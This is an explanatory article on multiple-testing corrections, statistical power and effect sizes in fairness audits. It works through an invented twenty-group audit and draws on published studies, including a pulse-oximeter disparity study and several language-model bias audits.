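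| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.005 (pass) | 0.0050 (pass) | 0.005 (pass) |
| 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 (pass) | 0.010 (pass) |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 (pass) |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 (pass) |
| 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
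| 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and declares that gap along with every gap that has a smaller p-value, so a gap can be declared even if it misses its own threshold. If the third p-value were 0.016 instead of 0.012, it would be above its threshold of 0.015, but the auditors would still declare that gap because the fourth p-value passes.

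The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% because the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For ten tests, each with a threshold of 0.005, that sum is at most 0.05.

Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never declares fewer gaps, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except its simplicity. To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the true gap is zero in seven of the ten groups. Before the first false alarm, the auditors can have declared only real gaps, so at least seven tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/7. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of those seven groups to have a p-value below 0.05/7, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

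Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the gaps auditors declare. An audit that declares no gaps counts as a share of zero. The 5% limit applies to the average over many audits, and the share in any one audit may be far from it. If an audit declares four gaps, for example, the share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If there are no real gaps, every declared gap is a false alarm, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The two rates differ when there are many real gaps, because an audit that correctly declares 95 of them can also declare about five false ones and still have a share of about 5%.

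The guarantee auditors need depends on how they will use the result. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish flagging a group for which a system performs badly from certifying that it performs acceptably for a group. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, and accept control of the false discovery rate for flags. In one of their examples they set this rate at 10%, so roughly 90% of the flagged groups should truly have a false positive rate at least 5% above the average. Tang and colleagues instead distinguish formally declaring a violation from screening for early signs of trouble. They use Benjamini-Hochberg for formal declarations about several groups, but accept more false alarms in screening because missing a real gap may do more harm than an extra warning.

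### Overlapping groups and shared reference groups

The formula for 5, 20 and 100 tests assumes independence, but the tests in a fairness audit often depend on one another. Women over 80 are also women, so a high error rate among them raises the rate for women as a whole. The Bonferroni and Holm guarantees hold under any dependence, but the corrections can be stricter than necessary. In the extreme case where two groups contain exactly the same people, the two tests are identical, and Bonferroni halves the threshold unnecessarily.

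Comparing every group with the same reference group makes false alarms cluster. Suppose that auditors compare twenty groups with one reference group of the same size, and that all the true error rates are equal. If the reference group's measured rate happens to be low, all twenty gaps will look too large. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 42%, compared with 64% for independent tests, but the expected number is one in both cases. Audits with any false alarms therefore have 2.4 of them on average, rather than 1.6. Several significant gaps in the same direction may come from chance error in the reference group's rate, so auditors should not treat them as separate pieces of evidence.

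Wang notes that Benjamini-Hochberg is most reliable when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, meaning roughly that a small p-value in one test makes small p-values in the others more likely. With no assumption about dependence, the guarantee for m tests weakens by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten tests the factor is 2.9, so a nominal 5% false discovery rate could be as high as about 15%. Tang and colleagues' proof for their combination with Benjamini-Hochberg covers only large samples and groups that do not overlap. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026), which uses the same procedure to flag subgroups, assumes in its proof that the comparison rate is known. These conditions exclude many intersectional audits, in which groups overlap, some have only a few dozen members and the comparison rate is estimated from the same data.

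### The corrections applied to twenty groups

The invented audit compares each of its twenty groups with a known rate of 10%, so there is no shared reference error to worry about. For each group, the test divides the gap by the standard error that a true rate of 10% would imply:

| Group | Gap from 10% | Gap in standard errors | p-value | Passes alone | Passes among twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
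| A | +1 point | 3.33 | 0.0009 | yes | yes |
| B | +10 points | 1.67 | 0.096 | no | no |
| C | +5 points | 3.33 | 0.0009 | yes | yes |
| D | +7 points | 2.33 | 0.020 | yes | no |
| E | −10 points | −1.67 | 0.096 | no | no |

Bonferroni lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which raises the required gap from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. A and C pass, but D does not. Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg give the same result. D's p-value of 0.020 is above both the Holm threshold of 0.05/18, or 0.0028, and the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold of 0.05 × 3/20, or 0.0075. To pass Bonferroni, D would need 20 mistakes among its 100 people instead of 17, and B would need 8 among 25 instead of 5.

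A correction only works if the p-values are right. The Wald method gives group E a standard error of zero, so it would give it a p-value of zero, which is below the Bonferroni threshold for any number of groups.

### What counts as one family

The Bonferroni threshold depends on the number of tests in the family, so someone has to decide which tests belong together. Wang lists the factors that multiply the number of tests in a fairness audit: groups, metrics, decision thresholds, and the models or settings that developers try. Testing five versions of a model on twenty groups with three error rates gives 300 tests.

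The choice can reverse the results of the invented audit. Suppose the auditors also measure each group's false positive and false negative rates and put all 60 tests in one family. Bonferroni's threshold falls to 0.00083. The p-values for A and C are 0.00086, so neither passes, although their error rates have not changed. Benjamini-Hochberg would still declare both, because its threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.0017. If instead the auditors had named D and one other group before the audit as the only two that mattered, the threshold would be 0.025 and D would pass.

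Published audits differ widely in which tests they correct together. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), which studies explanations written by language models, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction separately within small batches that never mix yes-or-no metrics with continuous ones or combine unrelated protected attributes. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) instead puts every metric and every variant into one batch of up to 90 tests. Both choices are defensible, but two auditors who choose differently can reach opposite verdicts from the same p-values.

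The star signs show how researchers can count too few tests. Aspirin was associated with 9% higher odds of death among patients born under Libra or Gemini, and with 28% lower odds among everyone else. If someone had named those two signs in advance, a test of whether aspirin worked differently for them would have given a p-value of roughly 0.002. That would pass a Bonferroni correction for twelve star signs, which sets the threshold at 0.0042. But the researchers chose a pair of signs, and there are 66 possible pairs. Correcting for 66 tests lowers the threshold to 0.0008, and the result no longer passes. The correction has to count every comparison that the researchers would have reported if the data had come out differently. When they choose groups by looking at the results, those comparisons can be too numerous or too vaguely defined to count, and they need tests designed to remain valid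 after a search.

This is the main reason to fix the family in advance. If auditors choose it afterwards, they can make D significant by deciding that only two groups ever mattered, and a developer can make A and C disappear by adding forty irrelevant tests. Wang recommends the following workflow:

1. Before looking at the results, write down a small number of primary comparisons, which should be the disparities that the auditors will act on, and the rule for when to stop testing.
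2. Apply a correction to those comparisons.
3. Treat everything else as exploratory, and ask for replication or other evidence before making a high-stakes claim from it.

Specifying subgroup analyses in advance does not help much if the plan includes every subgroup. Peto would trust a single subgroup analysis more if the researchers had specified it in advance, with a reason and a predicted direction. For example, heart attack researchers expected clot-dissolving drugs to work better the sooner patients received them, and some trials planned to divide their results by hours since the pain began. But Peto warns that trials that specify several subgroup analyses in advance can still give answers that are wrong in important ways.

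### How well corrections control false alarms in practice

The best way to check a correction is to try it on a large set of real data known to contain no true differences. *Interpretable Assessment of Fairness During Model Evaluation* (Sepehri and DiCiccio, 2020) uses such data from LinkedIn. Companies often compare two versions of a product by showing each to a random half of their users. LinkedIn also runs dummy experiments, in which both halves see the same version, so any difference between them is due to chance. The researchers took 2,218 samples from dummy experiments in January 2020 and looked for differences in effect between 21 groups of users defined by country.

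Their method tests every pair of groups. If every pair differs significantly, it stops and reports the groups as different. Otherwise it merges the two most similar groups and tests again. Since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of groups, they divide the intended false alarm rate by 21², or 441. For an intended rate of 5%, each test has a p-value threshold of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a difference of about 3.9 standard errors.

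With the correction, the false alarm rate was close to the intended rate. It was slightly too high when the researchers set a very low intended rate, and lower than intended when they set a higher one. They had expected the second result because Bonferroni is often stricter than necessary. The first probably arises because the method assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution, an assumption that tends to be least accurate for the very extreme values a strict threshold relies on. The experiments measured the effects of product changes rather than error rates, but the problem of comparing many groups is the same.

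In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger family of tests, covering 738 pairs of identities, such as being both transgender and queer. They asked 13 open language models to rate the personality and mental health of 10,000 invented Indian people, and tested whether the ratings for each pair differed from the sum of the two identities' separate effects. Their correction makes use of the overlap between pairs. They generated 2,000 artificial datasets that kept the separate effects but removed any special effect of a combination, and recorded the largest standardised deviation among all 738 pairs in each dataset. They counted an observed deviation as real only if it exceeded 95% of those maxima.

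On benchmark data with no special effects, this method raised a false alarm in 4.7% of datasets when it used the answers to individual questions and in 8.7% when it used summary scores. A Bonferroni correction does not fix p-values that come from the wrong standard errors. On the same benchmark, a standard regression with this correction raised a false alarm in every dataset when it used individual questions. When Rahul and colleagues replaced its standard errors with ones that allow the noise to differ between groups, the figure fell to 3.3%. Another common test raised 66 false alarms per dataset, mainly because its null hypothesis was that identity has no effect at all, not that two identities have no special effect together.

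On the models' real answers, the corrected method found an average of 22 of the 738 pairs significant when it used summary scores. Uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level would have produced about 37 false positives even if no pair had a special effect. The strongest findings held up when the researchers drew 5,000 new people for five of the models. In the analysis of individual questions, the three main pairs were significant again in all five. These results show differences in how models describe people, but they do not show that the models make more mistakes about them.

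Correction can also change the conclusions of an ordinary audit. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested four models that predict whether a student will answer correctly. They measured disparity as the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every decision threshold. They made 44 comparisons across two datasets. In data from the Open University, all four models had significant gaps by both age and gender before correction. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction, the gender gap remained significant for three models and the age gap for none.

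The correction led to different conclusions about the age gaps, which measured 0.014 to 0.017, and the gender gaps, which measured 0.015 to 0.019. These gaps are nearly the same size, so the result does not show that the models treat age groups alike. The choice of test also limited what a correction could find. Dang and colleagues calculated p-values by shuffling the group labels 200 times, so no p-value could be smaller than 1/201, or about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 44 tests requires a p-value of about 0.0011 or less, so no gap could have passed it, however large. Auditors who plan to use Bonferroni on 44 tests need at least 879 shuffles.

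### When small samples are the limit

Correcting for the number of groups does not account for the number of people in each. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that does. It compares the rate of favourable decisions in a group with the rate among everyone else, using a test chosen by counting the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the Wald test. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian method that in effect adds one to each count, works out which true rates are plausible, and declares a gap only if zero lies outside the middle 95% of plausible gaps.

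The two methods can give very different results for tiny groups. One test sample from the Adult income data held two girls under 18 whose recorded race was "other". The Wald interval for their gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for two people, while the Bayesian interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488. Over 20 random divisions of the data, the procedure flagged 1,159 gaps when it used the Wald test almost everywhere and 1,097 when it switched methods at a group size of 30. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of the population gets an unfavourable decision, a group whose members all get one needs about 35 members before a test can show that it is worse off.

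However, they still test each group at the 0.05 level, with no correction for the number of groups. Race, age and sex define up to 89 groups in the Adult data, counting each attribute alone, in pairs and all three together. If no group really differed, testing all 89 would produce four or five false alarms on average. A Bonferroni correction could reduce that number, but it would also miss more real gaps. Correcting for twenty groups would raise the minimum group size from 35 members to about 64.

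In one audit of content moderation, the sample was too small for the correction to matter. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) rebuilt a published classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips. They compared clips in Vietnamese, clips in English and clips whose language the software could not identify. They counted a gap as real only if it was at least 5 points and remained significant after Holm's correction.

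The largest gap in false positive rates was 8 points. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 safe clips in an unidentified language (16.7%) and 4 of the 46 safe clips in English (8.7%). One fewer mistake among the 12 would have removed the gap. The gap's p-value was 0.59, and none of the six comparisons (three pairs of languages on two error rates) was significant before the Holm correction, so the correction changed none of the conclusions. The test had only about 11% power to detect a gap of the observed size. It would have had 80% power only if the true false positive rate for clips in an unidentified language had been around 45% to 50%. Dropping the correction would not have helped the auditors, who needed more safe clips to tell whether the gap was real.

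Subasi and Chudziak found firmer evidence earlier in the process, where they could use all 790 clips. The classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces of a clip's speech and on-screen text. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57% of its text and the median English clip 76%, with a p-value of 0.014. They placed this test in a family of four, separate from the six tests on the classifier's decisions. Its p-value was the second smallest of the four, so Holm's correction multiplied it by three, and the adjusted value of 0.042 narrowly passed. If all ten tests had been in one family, the correction would have multiplied it by nine, and the adjusted value of 0.126 would have failed.

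## The case against correcting

A correction reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, so it also causes auditors to miss more real gaps. Critics think this harm usually outweighs the benefit. Some believe that real differences between groups are so common that false alarms are a minor worry. Others argue that a claim about one group doesn't depend on how many other groups the auditors tested. Health researchers add that missing a gap can leave an injustice in place.

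### How often is the true gap zero?

In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that routine correction depends on a "universal null hypothesis", which treats chance as the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He thought this undermined empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws. He said scientists should follow up surprising results, even though some will turn out to be wrong.

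Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, considers it absurd to correct without estimating how common and how serious false alarms and missed gaps are. If every true gap is zero, the only possible mistake is a false alarm, and if every gap is real, the only possible mistake is to miss one. Correction might make sense for experiments on psychic powers, but it is harder to defend for the effects of drugs, where researchers expect real differences.

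The number of real gaps does make a large difference. Suppose auditors test 100 groups, 50 of which have real gaps, and an uncorrected test has 50% power to detect each one. On average, they would get roughly these results:

| Rule | Real gaps found | False alarms | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25 | 2.5 | 9% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 10 | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| Bonferroni | 3 | 0.03 | 1% |

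In the earlier example with only 10 real gaps, nearly half of the uncorrected findings were false. With 50 real gaps, Bonferroni has a power of about 6% and loses 22 real findings to avoid 2.5 false ones. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, say that Bonferroni suits only cases where real effects are very rare and false alarms are so harmful that power of a few per cent is acceptable.

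Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that false alarms can add up even when most gaps are real. If only two of the true gaps are zero, the chance of at least one false alarm is close to 10%. He adds that sampling can distort the size of a real difference, and sometimes its direction.

For example, suppose the true error rate is 11% in a group of 100 people, and auditors compare it with a known rate of 10%. They will declare a gap only if the system makes at least 16 errors or at most 4, which happens about 9% of the time. Every gap they declare will be at least 6 points, six times the true gap. About one in eight will have the wrong sign, so the group will appear better off when it is worse off. Uncorrected tests can therefore mislead people about small gaps, even if Rothman is right that few gaps are exactly zero.

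### Claims about one group

Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that the need for a correction depends on what auditors claim, regardless of how many gaps are real. If they claim that at least one of twenty groups has a gap, they have twenty chances to be wrong, so they need a correction. A claim that group D has a gap relies on only one test, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm when D's true gap is zero, however many groups the auditors test.

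In the invented audit, this rule leads auditors to declare gaps for A, C and D, including D, which failed all three corrections. They declare no gap for B or E, which fail even without a correction.

Rubin objects when researchers correct for a joint claim but make only separate claims. He cites a review by García-Pérez of 109 articles that used corrections, drawn from two psychology journals. In every article, the researchers interpreted their tests individually. In one of Rubin's examples, Janssen and colleagues compared students who studied one topic at a time with students who mixed topics. They tested two outcomes at the 0.025 level and got p-values of 0.003 and 0.048, so they reported only the first difference as significant. Both would have been significant at the 0.05 level. In another example, the researchers added the correction because a peer reviewer asked for it.

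In *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998), Perneger made the related complaint that a correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. Group D has 17 errors among 100 people no matter how many other groups the auditors examine.

The statistician Goeman, who reviewed an earlier paper by Rubin in 2022, thinks this view misunderstands the family-wise error rate, which covers any mixture of real and zero gaps. With twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm only falls from 64% to 60% if two of the gaps are real. Controlling the rate therefore limits false claims about named groups, as well as false claims that some group has a gap. Goeman also finds Rubin's rule illogical, because it would let auditors say that group D has a gap but not that at least one group does, even though the second claim follows from the first.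 Greenland (2022), who also reviewed the paper, agreed with Rubin and wrote that many epidemiologists had long held his position.

Rubin and Goeman describe different error rates. Rubin's 5% is the chance of declaring a gap for a group whose true gap is zero. The chance that a declared gap is false can be much higher. Goeman would accept an argument for uncorrected tests if the researchers presented all the results side by side with equal emphasis. An auditor who publishes all twenty p-values in one table can therefore make a better case for leaving them uncorrected than one who puts group D in a headline.

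### When a missed gap hides an injustice

Pulse oximeters are an example of the harm a missed gap can do. They estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. *KAISEN* cites a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues in which dangerously low oxygen that the device missed was three times as common among Black patients as among white patients.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended testing new oximeters on at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the participants if that was more. That was too few people to compare groups, and dropping a statistical correction would not have solved the problem. In 2025, the FDA responded to concerns about skin pigmentation with a draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. MedTech Dive reports that the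 draft raised the recommended number of participants to at least 150.

Kim, Buto and colleagues, writing for Evidence for Action, a US research programme on health equity, argue that correction should not be the default in health equity research. Studies of racial inequality often have small groups and therefore little power, and correction makes them even more likely to miss an inequality that exists. Researchers in this field also often have good reason to expect a difference. Kim, Buto and colleagues accept correction in genetics, where researchers may test millions of variants with no specific hypothesis about any of them.

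They support this with a simulation of food insecurity among 1,000 people. The average score was the same for Black, Latine and white people, and 0.365 standard deviations higher (meaning worse) for a group of 100 called "other". They compared each group with the 430 white people. They then split the "other" group into 70 Asian and Pacific Islander people and 30 Indigenous people, both with the same true gap of 0.365. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and averaged the p-values:

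| Group | People | True gap | No correction | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the split* | | | | | |
| Black | 320 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Latine | 150 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Other | 100 | 0.365 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *After the split* | | | | | |
| Black | 320 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Latine | 150 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 70 | 0.365 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
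| Indigenous | 30 | 0.365 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Both corrections raised the average p-value for the group of 70 above 0.05. Kim and colleagues conclude that a researcher who used either correction would wrongly say that this group was no different from white people. They also ran a joint test of whether all the groups had the same average. Its average p-value rose from 0.04 before the split to 0.05 after it, which they treat as a change from significant to non-significant.

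However, an average p-value says little about how often a test finds a gap, because a few samples with large p-values can raise it a lot. For the group of 70, the average after Bonferroni was 0.13, but about half of all samples would give a corrected p-value below 0.02. It is more informative to calculate the power directly. The standard error of the difference between two averages, in standard deviations, is √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For 70 people compared with 430, that is 0.129, so the true gap is 2.83 standard errors. An uncorrected test requires 1.96 standard errors, and Bonferroni for four tests requires 2.50. This gives the following chances of detecting each gap:

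| Group | People | No correction | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other, undivided | 100 | 91% | 81% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 70 | 81% | 63% |
| Indigenous | 30 | 49% | 29% |

(The undivided group is one of three comparisons, so its Bonferroni threshold is slightly less strict.) The correction makes these gaps harder to detect, but the group of 70 is still more likely than not to show a significant difference. For the group of 30, the split reduces the chance of detection more than the correction does, from 91% to 49%, and Bonferroni then lowers it to 29%. The correction has the larger effect for the group of 70, lowering the chance by 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for the split.

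The change in the joint test is also smaller than it looks. The split lowers its power from about 84% to about 80%, so most studies of this kind would still find a difference.

An earlier version of the article, Evidence for Action's *Common (mis)uses and ways forward in multiple comparison adjustments*, warned that researchers could make almost any racial difference non-significant by defining more and smaller groups. That is true, but smaller groups also make uncorrected tests less likely to detect a difference. If the researchers split the 100 people into ten groups of ten, they would detect each group's gap only 21% of the time without a correction, and 4% of the time with Bonferroni for all twelve comparisons.

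In the simulation, the true gap is zero for Black and Latine people, so any significant difference for them is a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces the chance of at least one false alarm from about 9% to about 2%, a benefit that Kim and colleagues do not report. They also treat a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Frane calls this a misuse of the test, because such a result only means that the data cannot rule out a zero gap.

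### How many people a test needs

Frane argues that the proper way to miss fewer gaps is to test more people, not to accept more false alarms. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number required when two groups may differ in size:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (V₁/s + V₂/(1 − s)) / (gap − tolerance)²

- z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 0.05 level, and 3.02 with Bonferroni for twenty tests.
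- z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power.
- V₁ and V₂ are the variances for one person in each group. For an overall error rate p, the variance is p(1 − p).
- s is the share of the sample that comes from the first group.
- The gap is the true difference the auditors want to be able to detect, and the tolerance is the largest difference they have decided to accept, which may be zero.

Auditors who tolerate no gap between groups need about 680 people in each group to detect an error rate of 15% in one against 10% in the other. Correcting for twenty tests raises that to about 1,300, almost doubling the data they must collect. If they instead tolerate a gap of 2 points, the denominator in the sample-size formula falls from 0.05² to 0.03², and they need about 1,900 people in each group even without the correction.

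Random sampling requires more people when one group is small. If the first group makes up 7% of the sample, the auditors need about 6,000 people in total, including 420 from that group. With the correction, they need about 11,500. Singh and colleagues show that the design needing the fewest people samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation, √V. Here, that means drawing 54% of the sample from the first group, which is so close to an equal split that it reduces the total by only about ten people.

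Comparing false positive or false negative rates requires more people because their denominators are smaller. If 11.6% of patients return to hospital, as in Zhang and Chu's diabetes records, detecting a difference between false negative rates of 15% and 10% takes about 5,900 patients per group instead of 680. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether people in a US survey earn more than $50,000. Its true positive rate was 79% for white people and 68% for Black people, and detecting a gap of that size would take 1,379 people under the design that needs the fewest people.

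Auditors who cannot collect more people can calculate what they are able to find. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a test finds with a stated power. Here it is for groups of the sizes in the invented audit, compared with the known rate of 10%, at 80% power:

| People in the group | No correction | Bonferroni for twenty tests |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 13 points |
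| 400 | 4.4 points | 6.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |

Bonferroni raises the minimum detectable gap by about 40%, while having a quarter as many people roughly doubles it. Group B's observed gap of 10 points is only half the gap that a test on 25 people can reliably detect, even without a correction. Reporting "no difference" for this group would be wrong. It would be better to report the gap with its interval, from about 1 point below the comparison rate to 29 points above it.

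*KAISEN* applied a similar calculation to 15 demographic attributes in simulated patient records for 16 diseases. The largest gap in true or false positive rates between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the minimum detectable gap for age was 33 points, so the result was not evidence that the models treated age groups alike. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had about three patients with the disease, and the minimum detectable gap was 102 points, which is above the maximum possible gap of 100.

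These figures are rough because the calculation assumes that both groups in a comparison are as small as the smallest group for that attribute. The neighbourhood deprivation gap averaged 54 points, below its calculated minimum of 67, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases. The calculation is still a useful warning when a group has only a few cases.

Some Māori health researchers in New Zealand have called for "equal explanatory power", which means sampling as many Māori as non-Māori even though Māori are a minority of the population. When that is impossible, researchers can sample more people from the groups that matter most and avoid dividing age into needlessly narrow bands. If they only want to know whether a group is worse off, they can also use a one-sided test, which lowers the required sample from 680 people per group to about 540 but cannot detect that a group is better off. For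 very small groups, interviews may be more informative than a statistical test.

### Planned comparisons and groups picked afterwards

Critics of correction often say that researchers had good reason to expect a difference. This argument is strong if they expected it in a particular group. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give an example from a trial of a drug for advanced cancer, which compared patients on the drug with patients on a placebo for ten characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for the Karnofsky index, a measure of how well patients can function. The Bonferroni correction multiplies it by ten, giving 0.07, which is not significant. If the researchers had declared before the trial that this index was their main interest, they would have needed no correction, and 0.007 would have been significant.

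The same data can therefore support different conclusions for different people. Pawitan and Sjölander imagine a second team that studies only the Karnofsky index and asks for that part of the data. It seems reasonable for this team to use the uncorrected p-value. But if the first team looked at all ten results and then contacted the specialists in whichever characteristic had the best result, the correction would be needed again, because the result would have influenced the choice of comparison.

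Planning many comparisons in advance doesn't protect against false positives as well as planning only one. Frane sees no scientific basis for exempting planned tests from correction. Planning stops researchers from choosing comparisons to suit the results, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests that could produce a false positive. A general belief that a system probably treats some groups worse is not evidence about any one of the twenty.

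Unplanned comparisons are more dangerous. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* describes a study that made 90 comparisons between male and female animals and found five significant differences, about as many as chance alone would produce. Greenland and Hofman strongly criticise Bonferroni, but they also warn that making no formal adjustment is likely to be very misleading when researchers explore many weak possibilities. They prefer models that estimate all the effects together.

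Group D in the invented audit could belong to either case. If its members had complained about the system beforehand and the auditors had set out to check, its p-value of 0.020 would be reasonable evidence of a gap. If the auditors noticed D only because its error rate was among the highest of twenty, they would need to allow for the other nineteen groups or test new people from D. The new test would need no correction because it would be a single planned comparison. If D's true error rate is 17%, as observed, about 170 new people would give the test 80% power. But picking a group for its high error rate tends to exaggerate its gap, and if the true rate is only 14%, the auditors would need about 480.

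## The case for judging by the size of the gap

A p-value depends on both the size of a gap and the number of people tested, so with enough people even a tiny gap becomes significant. Suppose a group of one million people had an error rate of 10.1%, compared with the invented audit's known rate of 10%. The gap would be only a tenth of a percentage point, yet its p-value would be 0.0009, the same as for groups A and C. It would still be significant after a correction for twenty tests, because the gap is probably real, though very small.

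Some auditors therefore want to decide how large a gap matters before checking whether the data show one that large. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) take this view in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* and use significance tests only for initial screening. Choosing a scale for "large" is difficult because auditors can measure a gap in standard deviations, in percentage points or as a ratio.

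### Cohen's d and Cohen's h

Cohen's d measures a gap in standard deviations:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation among individuals.

*How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on statistical power, explains that d shows how much two groups overlap. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other only 56% of the time. When d is 0.8, this rises to 71%.

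For an error rate, the standard deviation among individuals is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 at the comparison rate of 10%. Dividing each gap in the invented audit by 0.3 gives its d.

Cohen's h is an alternative for proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂), with the angles in radians.

The standard error of a proportion depends on the proportion itself, and the arcsine transformation makes it nearly constant. Gaps with the same h are therefore about equally easy to detect in samples of the same size. A 5-point rise from 50% to 55% has an h of 0.10, while a 5-point rise from 1% to 6% has an h of 0.29.

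| Group | People | Gap | d | h | Gap in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | +1 point | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.33 | 0.0009 |
| C | 400 | +5 points | 0.17 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 0.0009 |
| D | 100 | +7 points | 0.23 | 0.21 | 2.33 | 0.020 |
| B | 25 | +10 points | 0.33 | 0.28 | 1.67 | 0.096 |
| E | 25 | −10 points | −0.33 | −0.64 | −1.67 | 0.096 |

A and C share the lowest p-value, but A has the smallest d. B has the largest d of the four groups above 10%, yet its gap is not significant. This happens because the gap in standard errors equals d × √n when auditors compare the error rate of a group of n people with a known rate. A's d is therefore multiplied by 100, and B's by only 5.

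The two measures give similar values except for group E, where h is almost twice as large as d. The arcsine stretches the scale near 0%, so h is very sensitive to single mistakes there. If the system had made one mistake in group E instead of none, h would have been −0.24 rather than −0.64.

### Where 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 come from

By convention, a d or h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed these values in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, first published in 1969. Researchers have to assume an effect size to calculate a sample size, and Cohen wanted to give them a default when they had nothing better. He chose the values by judgement and illustrated them with everyday differences, such as those in girls' average height. The difference between 15- and 16-year-olds is small, the difference between 14- and 18-year-olds is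 medium, and the difference between 13- and 18-year-olds is large.

Cohen warned that "small" and "large" only have meaning relative to a field of research, and recommended his values only when researchers had no better basis. Even within his own field, those values can be a poor guide. According to *How big a sample do I need?*, effective educational and therapeutic programmes seldom have a d above 0.3 or 0.4, so a "small" effect may be close to the best that such programmes achieve.

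Cohen's benchmarks fit error rates badly. With a comparison rate of 10%, a d of 0.2 corresponds to an error rate of 16%, a d of 0.5 to 25% and a d of 0.8 to 34%. An auditor who ignored every gap below "medium" (0.5) would accept a system that gets 24% of one group wrong, well over twice the comparison rate. The benchmarks also don't account for how a mistake affects the person concerned.

### Noise, rare harms and the wrong denominator

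Dividing a gap by the standard deviation gives the effect size d, but does not make the gap more certain. For a group of n people compared with a known average, the standard error of d is about 1/√n, which is 0.2 for 25 people. If there is no true gap, the observed d will be more than 0.2 away from zero about 32% of the time. (If the reference group also has only 25 people, this rises to 48%.) If twenty groups of 25 had no true gaps, an auditor who flagged every d more than 0.2 from zero would raise about six false alarms on average, whereas uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level would raise one.

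The 32% applies to measures that vary smoothly, such as essay scores. Error rates in a group of 25 move in steps of 4 points, so the exact wording of the rule matters. At a true rate of 10%, d is beyond 0.2 in either direction for 17% of groups and exactly 0.2 for another 34%. A rule that flags "more than 0.2" would therefore raise false alarms for 17% of groups, compared with 51% for a rule that flags "0.2 or more".

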